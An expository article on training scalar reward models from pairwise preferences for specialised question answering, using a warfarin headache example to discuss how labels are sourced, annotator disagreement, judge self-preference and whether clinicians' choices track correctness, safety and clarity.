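# Training scalar reward models from pairwise preferences for question answering in specialised domains

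## What a reward model does in specialised question answering

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this number in place of human judgement when there are too many answers for people to read. Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answers mostly get higher numbers. The technique is the same in any subject, but few people are qualified to compare answers in medicine or law, and a fluent wrong answer can harm someone. The single number also has to reflect whether a medical answer is correct, safe to act on and clear to the person who asked.

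### Why a free-text answer needs a learned judge

An exam might ask which painkiller suits a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and list ibuprofen, aspirin, naproxen and acetaminophen (paracetamol) as options. A program can mark the answer by checking it against a key. But when a patient types "I take warfarin. What can I take for a headache?", the reply is a paragraph, and no key covers every acceptable paragraph. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that clinically correct replies can differ in wording, detail, order and terminology. A single reply can also mix true and false statements.

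The obvious workaround is to have an expert write a reference answer and count the words or short phrases that a new answer shares with it, as the long-established metrics BLEU and ROUGE do. According to *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks* (2025), these metrics are often inadequate for open medical answers because they miss different wordings of the same medical meaning and are highly sensitive to length. A count of shared single words can also score a dangerous answer as highly as a correct one, since "Take acetaminophen and avoid ibuprofen" and "take ibuprofen and avoid acetaminophen" contain exactly the same words. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, doesn't use a reference answer. It uses the original physician's reply only to help draft a list of criteria for each case, which other physicians revise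 until they approve it.

Physicians can judge free-text answers, but there are too many for them to judge. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) describes a study that was large for the field, with 2,800 answers to questions from 100 patient cases. Evaluating them took 25,200 human judgements, or nine per answer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health. At one question each, that is over 100,000 times as many answers every week as the study covered.

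Developers tend to prefer a mechanical check to a learned judge when one exists. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose language models at Nvidia, using rules to check mathematics, program execution to check much of the code, and a reward model to score open-ended answers. They left mathematics out of the reward-model stage because including it in early experiments lowered results on a competition benchmark by 2%. No comparable rule exists for checking an answer to the warfarin patient's question.

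### From comparisons to a score

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, write each item of training data as a question $q$ with two answers, $a^+$ and $a^-$, of which the annotator preferred $a^+$. Such an item is called a preference pair. The accepted answer is $a^+$ (many papers call it "chosen"), and the rejected answer is $a^-$. The question includes any context that comes with it, such as a case history, and the answer is the whole text of the reply. A reward model is a function $r(q, a)$ that outputs a single number, the scalar reward. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Patients see only the policy's text, not the reward model's output.

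To build a reward model, developers collect questions, obtain two answers to each, and have people or another model mark the better one. They then take an existing language model and add a scalar head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the question and answer into one number. Training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Developers check the result on pairs they held back from training, and can then use the reward model to score answers that no human has seen. Wang and colleagues used 82,000 preference pairs to train a reward model from a language model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), making one pass over the data. They then used it to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The reward model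 was therefore several times the size of the models whose answers it scored.

Both *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describe comparisons as often easier to obtain and more reliable than scores. Two physicians may disagree on whether an answer deserves a six or an eight out of ten and still agree that it is better than another. However, a reward learned from comparisons has no fixed scale, so nobody can infer from a reward of 3.2 alone that an answer is safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". The training data support only the claim that whoever labelled the pairs would probably prefer one answer to a question over another.

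### Three uses of the score

Developers can use the score without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to the same question, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With N = 16, the policy must generate sixteen answers instead of one. The method can return a good answer only if there is one among those the policy generated.

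Reward models also label new preference pairs. The policy writes two answers to a question, the one with the higher score becomes the accepted answer, and the pair is used for further training. Ye and colleagues note that feedback from a model, unlike feedback from people, is available in real time. This makes it practical to run direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, in repeated rounds. In each round, the reward model labels new answers from the updated policy. Clinicians don't have to review these pairs, so the reward model's mistakes become training labels.

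The best-known use of a reward model is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the policy writes eight answers to a question and the reward model scores them all. The training program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. A run of roughly 800 steps with batches of 128 needs more than 100,000 scores, which no panel of experts could supply in time.

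This scheme compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. If all eight answers to the warfarin patient recommended ibuprofen, some would still score above average, and training would make them more likely. Best-of-N selection has the same weakness, since it picks the highest-scoring of sixteen answers even when all sixteen are bad.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) credits the standard procedure for learning a reward from preferences to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 had people compare short clips of simulated robots and video-game play and trained a reward function on their choices. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to language models that follow written instructions, and much of the industry adopted it. Scalar reward models "remain the standard reward interface" in training from human feedback, according to *Open Rubric System*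 (2026), which presents a different kind of judge. Nemotron-Cascade used a scalar reward model at the end of 2025.

There are now alternatives to scalar reward models. Ye and colleagues trained a judge that chooses between two answers and writes out its reasons. *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended medical questions, where a language model checks a written list of criteria one by one.

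### One question and three answers

The warfarin question is useful because the medicine behind it is fairly settled. The NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* tells patients that paracetamol is safe with warfarin at the lowest dose that controls the pain, and that they should not take ibuprofen or aspirin unless a doctor has agreed. Ibuprofen and aspirin are nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), which raise the chance of bleeding. *Warfarin* (2009), from the British drug regulator, the MHRA, lists NSAIDs among the medicines to avoid if possible and otherwise to give only with caution and closer monitoring. It also states that the regulator received 297 reports of fatal suspected reactions to warfarin between 1963 and 2008, of which 208 involved haemorrhage.

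Paracetamol needs its own caveat, because taking more than four 500 mg tablets a day for longer than a few days may slow clotting further, according to the NHS. *Acetaminophen and warfarin*, a report on two skin-surgery patients, describes a woman who took 1,000 mg every six hours after her operation, twice the NHS's daily threshold. Three days later she came back bleeding from the wound. Her INR, a laboratory measure that rises as blood takes longer to clot, was 5.1 against a target of 2.5 to 4.0.

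Suppose, then, that the patient with the headache could receive any of three answers.

Answer A is short: "Take acetaminophen (paracetamol), as little as you need. Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin unless your doctor has prescribed them, because they make bleeding more likely. If you find yourself taking acetaminophen regularly, have your clotting checked."

Answer B is about four times as long. It opens with a sympathetic sentence and has headings and bullet points. It suggests water, rest and a dark room, and lists the symptoms that should send someone to hospital. Under "Medication" it recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen with food. Almost all of the other sentences in it are true.

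Answer C has the same content as Answer A but is written in the language of a drug reference: "Paracetamol is the preferred analgesic, at minimum effective dose. Avoid concomitant NSAIDs, including aspirin, unless specifically indicated, owing to additive haemorrhagic risk. Prolonged regular use may potentiate anticoagulation; monitor INR."

Correctness is whether an answer's claims are true according to current medical knowledge. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated medical answers on several criteria. One was accuracy, which covers both factual correctness and agreement with up-to-date guidelines. Safety corresponds to the paper's harmlessness criterion, which is about avoiding harmful or dangerous recommendations. Clarity is how easily the person who asked can understand the answer and act on it.

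Correctness and safety usually go together, but not always. "Take acetaminophen for as long as the headaches last" names the right drug but could still lead to what happened to the surgical patient. "Take no painkiller of any kind with warfarin" is false, but following it would leave the headache untreated without causing a bleed. Guidelines also differ a little between countries. Under FDA's *Organ-Specific Warnings* (2010), American labels must tell people on warfarin to ask a doctor or pharmacist before they take acetaminophen, while the NHS calls the drug safe at a low dose. An American pharmacist could therefore fairly mark answer A down for omitting that step.

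Clarity depends on the reader. A pharmacist would find C clear, perhaps clearer than A, but a patient who does not know what "concomitant" or "INR" means could miss both warnings. The choice of labeller therefore matters, because a clinician who compares A with C may judge them almost equally good.

| Answer | Correctness | Safety | Clarity for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Safe, with the warning about regular use | Clear, but plain |
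| B | Wrong on the drug, otherwise mostly true | Unsafe | Easiest to read and follow |
| C | Correct | Safe, if the patient understands the warnings | Poor |

A is more accurate and safer than B, but B is clearer. A and C state the same facts, so the choice between them depends on clarity, and A is clearer for this patient. The choice between B and C may depend on who makes it. Anyone who knows the pharmacology should choose C, but a patient who does not may well prefer B, because its instructions are easy to follow even though they are wrong. Either choice produces a preference pair of the same form, one question with an accepted and a rejected answer, and the pair does not record the reason for the choice.

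## Where accepted and rejected answers come from

Before training a reward model on the warfarin answers, a developer has to label the better answer in each pair. The labels can come from physicians, readers' votes on a question-and-answer site, or a stronger language model. If the question has an answer key, the developer can use it to sort a policy's answers into right and wrong. The developer can also make a good answer worse on purpose, so that nobody has to judge which of the two is better. These methods cost from almost nothing to a couple of dollars a pair, and each produces different kinds of labelling errors.

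### Physicians, readers and stronger models

Physicians are the obvious judges and the most expensive. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare the answers in each of 7,034 pairs, and had physicians revise a list of criteria for each pair. They report 632.2 hours of work at $24 an hour, a total of $15,172.80, or about $2.16 and a little over five minutes per pair. If the total covers all of the work, those five minutes included at least five readings (three comparisons, a review and an audit), which is quick for two long medical answers. A hurried physician may choose the more fluent answer, a risk that Elhassan and colleagues see in any forced choice.

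Votes are easy to obtain because sites such as Stack Exchange have collected them for years, but they are noisy. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that an answer's position on the page affects its votes and that popular answers attract further votes whatever their quality. In medicine, many of the voters would be patients, who could easily vote for answer B.

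A stronger language model can rank thousands of answers overnight, and the medical preference dataset UltraMedical took its labels from GPT-4 this way. The typical error with this method is that a model favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising American physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Because a model's own answer may deserve a high place, the study compared the place each model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias persisted with and without a written rubric, and naming the model behind each answer reduced it by less than a tenth of a place.

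### From a ranking to pairs

A ranking of $k$ answers contains

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

pairs, since each answer meets $k-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. Eight answers give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The 4,960 rankings that Ansari and colleagues collected would come to 138,880. The same arithmetic shows what favouritism does to training data. An answer's rank is one plus the number of answers above it, so an advantage of 1.22 places means that a judge's own answer wins, on average, 1.22 more of its seven pairs than it would under the other judges.

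When a judge ranks eight answers, the resulting 28 pairs carry less information than 28 separate comparisons, because the seven pairs of neighbours in the ranking determine the other 21. Eight answers can be ordered in 40,320 ways, slightly more than the number of possible outcomes of 15 yes-or-no questions. Errors are also correlated. If the judge misreads the worst answer and ranks it first, all seven pairs that include it are wrong.

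In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had people rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, because this was a faster way to collect comparisons. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training answers at the expense of new ones. For a prompt with $k$ answers, each answer was used in $k-1$ separate updates, so one pass amounted to several. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, the group of examples that training processes before it adjusts the model. With eight answers, the model then processes each one once instead of seven times.

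They also divided the training error for each prompt by its number of answer pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate. A prompt with nine answers yields 36 pairs, so it would count six times as much as a prompt with four answers, which yields six pairs.

### Answer keys and deliberate errors

Exam questions come with an answer key, which a developer can use to sort a policy's answers. For the multiple-choice warfarin question, the developer can sample sixteen answers, accept those that end in acetaminophen and reject those that end in ibuprofen. *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding* (2026) applies this idea to medical calculations. The researchers had a model write short programs, ran them, and paired those that failed or gave a wrong result with correct ones. The wrong programs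 often differed from the correct ones by a single coefficient or variable, which no annotator had to find.

An answer key covers only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a study of medical reasoning, reports that its model could reach the right letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, partly because multiple-choice answers are easy to guess. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a chain of reasoning that includes an invented laboratory result, relies on it for several steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis of a tumour. That chain would pass a check against an answer key. For medical and legal questions, *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accepts only reasoning that reaches the correct answer without an erroneous step. This makes better pairs, but a person or an automated checker then has to check the steps. A key also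 can't help with clarity, because answers A and C would count as equally right.

Developers can create a rejected answer by adding errors to a sound one, so they know which of the two is worse. Zheng and colleagues had language models damage sound medical reasoning in 14 specified ways, such as removing a safety check, altering a number or inventing a finding. The damaged version stays close to the original, so length and tone reveal little about which is worse. A model asked to insert an error may insert a harmless one or mark the wrong step, so the team had 86 physicians review the results. A model trained on the reviewed data caught 6.55 percentage points more of the erroneous steps than one trained without the review, and false alarms on correct reasoning fell from 5.6% to 2.1%.

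Planted errors may also be too easy to find. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes wrong answers that models gave without being told to and wrong answers that they gave when told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers were of the first kind. A reward model trained mainly on planted errors could therefore do well on held-out pairs of the same type and still miss the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

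### Axiomatic Preference Modeling

In December 2023, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research combined several of these methods. They started with 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, on subjects from biology to systems administration, with about 3.4 answers each. They objected that ordinary preference data doesn't show which principle lay behind a choice, so they first stated five principles (usefulness, relevance, groundedness, truthfulness and thoroughness) and then built pairs in which one answer should win on a given principle. They also had people compare examples of each type of pair.

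| Principle | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | People who preferred the accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | More upvotes | Fewer upvotes | 79.1% |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question | 73.9% |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT with search results | ChatGPT without them | 57.4% |
| Truthfulness | ChatGPT with search results | The same answer with its claims falsified | 74.5% |
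| Relevant evidence | ChatGPT with relevant passages | ChatGPT with irrelevant passages | 89.0% |
| Thoroughness | ChatGPT's merger of the two top-voted answers | An answer with fewer votes than either | 80.3% |

The usefulness figure compares the top-voted answer with the worst one, and the relevance figure measures how relevant top-voted answers are to the question. To judge thoroughness, people compared the merged answer with the top-voted answer, which is a harder test than the training pairs.

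The team removed any type of pair for which people preferred the intended answer less than 70% of the time. The direct test of groundedness failed, probably because ChatGPT already knew enough to answer Stack Exchange questions without a search. One version of the truthfulness pairs also failed, because people preferred the top-voted human answer only 61% of the time over a believable answer that the researchers had filled with false claims.

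To measure what the principles added, the team trained small reward models of about 220 million parameters on different mixtures of pairs and tested them on answers to 500 difficult research questions. At least three people judged each pair of test answers. The model trained on votes alone agreed with the majority 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It had been trained on human-written answers, but all the test answers came from language models, and it tended to rank GPT-4's answers near the bottom and an older model's at the top. Adding the relevance pairs did not help on this test (34.2%). Adding the groundedness pairs, which included answers written by ChatGPT, raised agreement to 56.5%, and the full set raised it to 66.8%. GPT-4, used as a judge, reached 65.4%.

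This is good evidence that votes alone are a poor basis for scoring machine-written answers, but weaker evidence that the model learned the principles themselves. On a separate set of 17,622 human-labelled pairs, the small model trained on the full set agreed with the labels 58.1% of the time, while always picking the longer answer would have matched them 56.7% of the time. The researchers saw signs of overfitting to the style and length of machine-written answers even in larger models trained on these pairs.

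### What the label leaves out

Every method produces one accepted and one rejected answer. The label doesn't record why the accepted answer was chosen, as with the warfarin answers, or how much better it was.

Some training data also records how much better one answer is than another. Rosset and colleagues set the target difference between two answers' scores to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. The target is 1 for answers with 100 and 10 votes, and about 0.08 for answers with 12 and 10. *MedGR²* (2025), which covers questions about medical images, grades each example individually instead of using pairs. Radiologists' original reports get 10, and answers made incoherent by deleting random phrases get 0.

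Ties are also lost unless the developer provides for them. A judge who must rank eight answers without ties has to invent an order for those that are equally good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained a reward model on majority labels from MultiPref, a general dataset. Where people agreed on a winner, the model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 79% chance of being preferred. Where most people had called a tie, the average was still 66%, although 50% would have meant no preference.

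A pair also doesn't show whether both answers are bad. Ratings of 5 and 4 out of 5 produce the same pair as ratings of 2 and 1. If two answers to the warfarin patient both recommend ibuprofen and one adds "with food", that one becomes the accepted answer. To identify such cases, Elhassan and colleagues asked clinicians to choose between the answers and also to score each one from −2 to +2, with negative scores for unacceptable content.

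### ClinAlign and the reasons behind a choice

Lyu and colleagues tried to recover the reason one answer is preferred over another. They began with 103,575 questions from public preference datasets, each with two answers, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. The existing labels came mostly from ordinary users, so three physicians relabelled each pair, and the majority choice became the new label. GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. They called the resulting dataset HealthRubrics.

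A physician reviewed each draft list, flagging incorrect criteria, clarifying ambiguous ones and adding clinical checks that GPT-5.1 had omitted. A second physician audited the changes, and the list went through another round unless both agreed. One round was enough for 75.3% of the lists, and none needed more than three. According to the researchers, physicians also repeatedly adjusted the criteria to the situation, put more weight on safety and changed how an answer should communicate. The team distilled these recurring edits into 119 reusable principles, which GPT-5.1 could turn into criteria for new questions without a physician.

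The criteria then served as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter policy. Another language model checked the answers against them, and no scalar head was used. The main test was HealthBench and its harder subset. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. A second benchmark, LLMEval-Med, includes a section on medical safety and ethics.

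| Criteria used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1 drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Generated from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole but only 1.7 on the hard questions, where the unrevised drafts had already gained 16 points. On safety and ethics, the revised criteria did worse than the drafts, which is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians' work made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. The experiment measures only the value of the physicians' editing, so it doesn't show that they contributed little overall. GPT-5.1 wrote its drafts knowing which answer the physicians preferred, so even the scores for the unrevised drafts reflect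 their judgement.

When the team used the principles to write criteria for 16,872 more questions, the score on the hard subset rose to 27.2, a larger gain than the physicians' editing had produced.

### When the experts disagree

The three physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the ClinAlign pairs. They split two to one on the rest, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. They agreed with the original users' labels 60% to 64% of the time, so physicians disagreed with lay people only slightly more often than with one another. For comparison, the labellers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who were not medical experts, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on general tasks.

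Agreement depends heavily on how different the answers are. Physicians who independently marked the errors planted by Zheng and colleagues agreed on 84.7% of the steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports lower agreement among its own researchers, who compared sets of four similar texts written by one model. They chose the same text as best about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they were trying to be consistent and had a shared understanding of the task.

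*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives the most detailed account of medical disagreement. It analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion, which is a different task from choosing between two answers. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so differences in how harshly physicians graded were not the main cause. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones.

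Missing information made a larger difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the question was clear but the medicine was unsettled. The warfarin patient's question lacks context because it gives neither the patient's latest INR nor any history of liver disease. One physician might accept answer A while another faults it for not asking about these. A developer could remove some disagreement by adding missing details to the questions before collecting labels, but probably not most of it, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

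If annotators still disagree about a pair, the developer can take the majority preference or drop the pair. Lyu and colleagues took the majority, so in 44.8% of their pairs one of the three physicians had preferred the rejected answer. Keeping only the unanimous pairs would have cut the dataset from 7,034 pairs to about 3,900. If physicians disagree mainly on borderline answers and incomplete questions, it would also have removed mostly those cases, and Elhassan and colleagues note that experts often agree least in the cases that matter most for safety. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs has cleaner labels but few close cases to learn from. If the developer filters the test pairs in the same way, pairwise accuracy will be higher than on the full range of questions.

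The public release of HelpSteer2, a general dataset from Nvidia, leaves out samples with high disagreement, which is easy to overlook. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings and found conflicting preferences in 24% of the full data, and in 39% of a second dataset, MultiPref. The conflicts came much more often from vague prompts and differing tastes in length, format or level of detail than from annotators' mistakes. Even when trained on every individual label, standard reward models scored the two answers in a disputed pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which annotators agreed.

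## What clinicians' choices say about correctness, safety and clarity

A reward model trained on clinicians' choices learns whatever leads clinicians to choose one answer over another. Its score should rise with safety if they usually choose the safer answer, but it may rise with length if they usually choose the longer one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which predates the medical studies, found that people's overall preferences between general texts under-represent factual accuracy. Because a preference pair alone doesn't show why an answer was chosen, some researchers also ask clinicians to rate each answer separately or explain their choice. Others ask a narrower question, such as which answer is more accurate.

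### Choices and ratings from the same clinician

Elhassan and colleagues run the largest of these studies. Their platform, MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), shows a clinician two answers without naming the models that wrote them. The clinician chooses one and rates both from −2 to +2 on each criterion, where −1 or lower counts as a failure. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, a workshop paper, analyses 18,685 choices. *Preferred, Not Safer*, from August 2026, covers 26,804 choices between answers from 13 models, made by more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. Both papers conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to clinical safety.

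Much of the argument in the later paper rests on two rates. Write $s(a)$ for the clinician's rating of an answer on one criterion. The safety contradiction rate is the share of choices in which the clinician rated the accepted answer strictly worse than the rejected one:

$$\text{SCR} = P\big(s(a^+) < s(a^-)\big)$$

The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which the clinician rated the accepted answer no better:

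$$\text{SNIR} = P\big(s(a^+) \le s(a^-)\big)$$

The second rate is the first plus the share of ties. Elhassan and colleagues calculated both rates on 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Criterion | Accepted answer worse (SCR) | Accepted answer no better (SNIR) | Tied | Accepted answer better | Choices that match the ratings, ties excluded |
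|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |

In 19.8% of the choices, the accepted answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria the clinician had rated.

The paper emphasises the SNIR column, where 39% to 46% of choices carry "no positive safety signal", but most of these choices are ties on harmlessness. For example, answers A and C to the warfarin patient would tie on accuracy and harmlessness, so a clinician who chose A for its plain wording would not have neglected safety. When clinicians did see a difference in harmlessness, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time.

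Ties are harmless only if both answers are acceptable, and the published rates don't distinguish ties where both answers scored +2 from ties where both scored −2. Some ties probably involve two bad answers, because 22% of answers failed on harmlessness when the case description was shorter than average, and 37% failed when it was longer.

The 93% to 97% figures may also be too high because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. Someone who already likes an answer may rate it generously on everything. Ratings from a second clinician who had not seen the choice would be a stricter test.

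### Ranking models and choosing between answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* reports that clinicians' most preferred model failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a more conservative model. One of the paper's figures shows a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness. However, recalculating the correlation from the paper's table of 12 models, using each model's preference score and rate of harmlessness failures, gives about −0.06. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so the table is weak evidence for a relationship in either direction.

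Some of the correlations that the paper reports by answer length are positive. Among shorter answers, the correlation between a model's preference score and its accuracy was 0.62, so clinicians tended to prefer the more accurate models. Among longer answers, it was 0.01. The correlation between preference score and harmlessness was 0.25 among shorter answers and −0.14 among longer ones.

Failure rates are difficult to compare between models because the models answered different questions. Clinicians in each specialty picked the models relevant to their work, and 11.5% of the contributions involved images such as electrocardiograms. Averaged over models, 31.2% of answers in pathology failed on harmlessness, against 1.4% in reproductive health. At those rates, a model tested only on reproductive health would fail 1.4% of the time, but the same model would fail about 11% of the time if a third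 of its cases came from pathology and the rest from reproductive health. That difference of about 10 points is nearly as large as the 10.8 points between the preferred model and the conservative one. Elhassan and colleagues caution against reading the failure rates as a controlled comparison.

Even if a model's popularity really doesn't match its safety, the labels may still be good. Suppose that models X and Y answer 100 questions. On 90 of them, both answers are safe and X's is clearer, so clinicians choose X. On the other ten, X recommends something dangerous and Y does not, so clinicians choose Y. X wins 90% of the comparisons and ranks first, even though clinicians chose the safer answer every time the two differed in safety.

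A leaderboard would hide the danger in this example, but a reward model trains on the individual pairs, including the ten about safety, which are labelled correctly. However, the other 90 pairs are about clarity. If the clearer answers in those pairs tend to share some feature, such as headings, the reward model may learn to score that feature highly even when the answer is dangerous.

Elhassan and colleagues also let the ratings override the choices wherever a clinician had flagged an answer as unsafe or inaccurate, then ranked the models again with the altered labels. Several conservative models moved up, and several persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. Part of this movement follows from the method, because the ratings that altered the labels are also used to measure which models are safe. In a reward model's training data, this rule would act as a safety veto. If it reversed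 only the choices that contradicted the clinician's own harmlessness rating, it would change 4% of the labels and leave the ties unchanged.

### Is completeness a surface feature?

Elhassan and colleagues then asked which features of the two answers best predict the choice. They fitted logistic models, which estimate the probability of an outcome from a set of features, and measured each model's fit with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$. This is 0 when the features don't help predict the choice and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

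| Features | Pseudo-$R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Behaviour: refusing, or referring the case onwards | 0.0002 |
| All features together | 0.731 |

The paper concludes that surface features outweigh safety, but the lead is small and the two groups overlap heavily. The safety ratings alone reach 0.551, the surface features alone reach 0.588, and the two together reach 0.731. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings therefore raises the figure by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could belong to either group, because an answer that a clinician rates as accurate usually gets good ratings for clarity and completeness too. When the researchers repeated the analysis within specialties, surface features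 were ahead in each specialty they list, with the smallest lead in internal medicine and the largest in urology, but the overlap makes those results hard to interpret too.

This grouping is open to question, because a developer may well want the score to reflect clarity, and an answer's safety can depend on its completeness. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice, and on 1,000 variants of them. Specialists had judged in advance how much good or harm each possible action would do. Depending on the system, following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

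Completeness and safety also overlap in the warfarin answers. If answer A lost its last sentence, about having clotting checked, it would be less complete and less safe, and a clinician who marked it down would be responding to both. Moving completeness into the safety group might well reverse the paper's result, but this can't be calculated from the published figures.

Length is a better candidate for a surface feature. In MOOVE, accepted answers were longer on average than rejected ones, while half of the longer answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23% of the shorter ones. Difficult cases tend to get long answers and also cause more failures, so these figures don't show that the longer of two answers to the same question is usually worse, or that clinicians prefer the more dangerous answers.

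### The reasons clinicians give

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website of the same name where clinicians ask their own questions and receive answers from two randomly selected models. Most users are doctors with verified American credentials. They can choose either answer, call a tie or reject both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models.

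The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, 15% more than the 3,804 for the rejected answers. To test whether length itself mattered, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model that accounted for each answer's style as well as which language model wrote it. An answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival in its use of bold text had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, while lists cut the odds by about a third. Length, headings and citations had no statistically significant effect.

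The analysis doesn't support the paper's conclusion that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality. The extended model gives each language model its own rating. If a language model wins partly because it always writes long answers, that advantage is counted in its rating, not in the length term. The confidence interval also includes a moderate effect of length.

The model ratings changed little after the adjustment for style, with a correlation of 0.96 between the original and adjusted ratings. It is unclear which model ranks first after the adjustment, because the paper's text names Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the supplementary table omits that model and puts GPT-4o first. A stable ranking shows only that style effects roughly cancel out over many comparisons. Style can still decide an individual choice that is then used as a training label.

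MedArena also invites clinicians to explain their preferences, and they did so for 153 of the 1,571. In the paper's results section, depth and detail made up about a third of the reasons, accuracy about a fifth, and presentation a smaller share. The abstract is therefore right that clinicians cited depth more often than factual accuracy, but wrong that they also cited clarity of presentation more often.

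A fifth of 153 is only about 30 comments, and the people who wrote comments may not be typical. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, sorted the comments into categories. Still, some comments show clinicians catching serious errors, such as a citation to an article that did not exist and a misidentified structure in a brain-tissue image. The reasons also varied by task. Presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons for questions about communicating with patients, while depth made up 75% for questions about paperwork.

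The reason a clinician gives for a choice is evidence of what they noticed, but not necessarily of what caused the choice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses ratings that 1,396 members of the public gave to 29,347 chatbot responses. The reasons people gave matched their impressions of a response better than measurable features of its text. The survey did not ask about length or formatting, but these were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. A clinician who writes "more detailed" may therefore be describing extra clinical content or just a longer answer.

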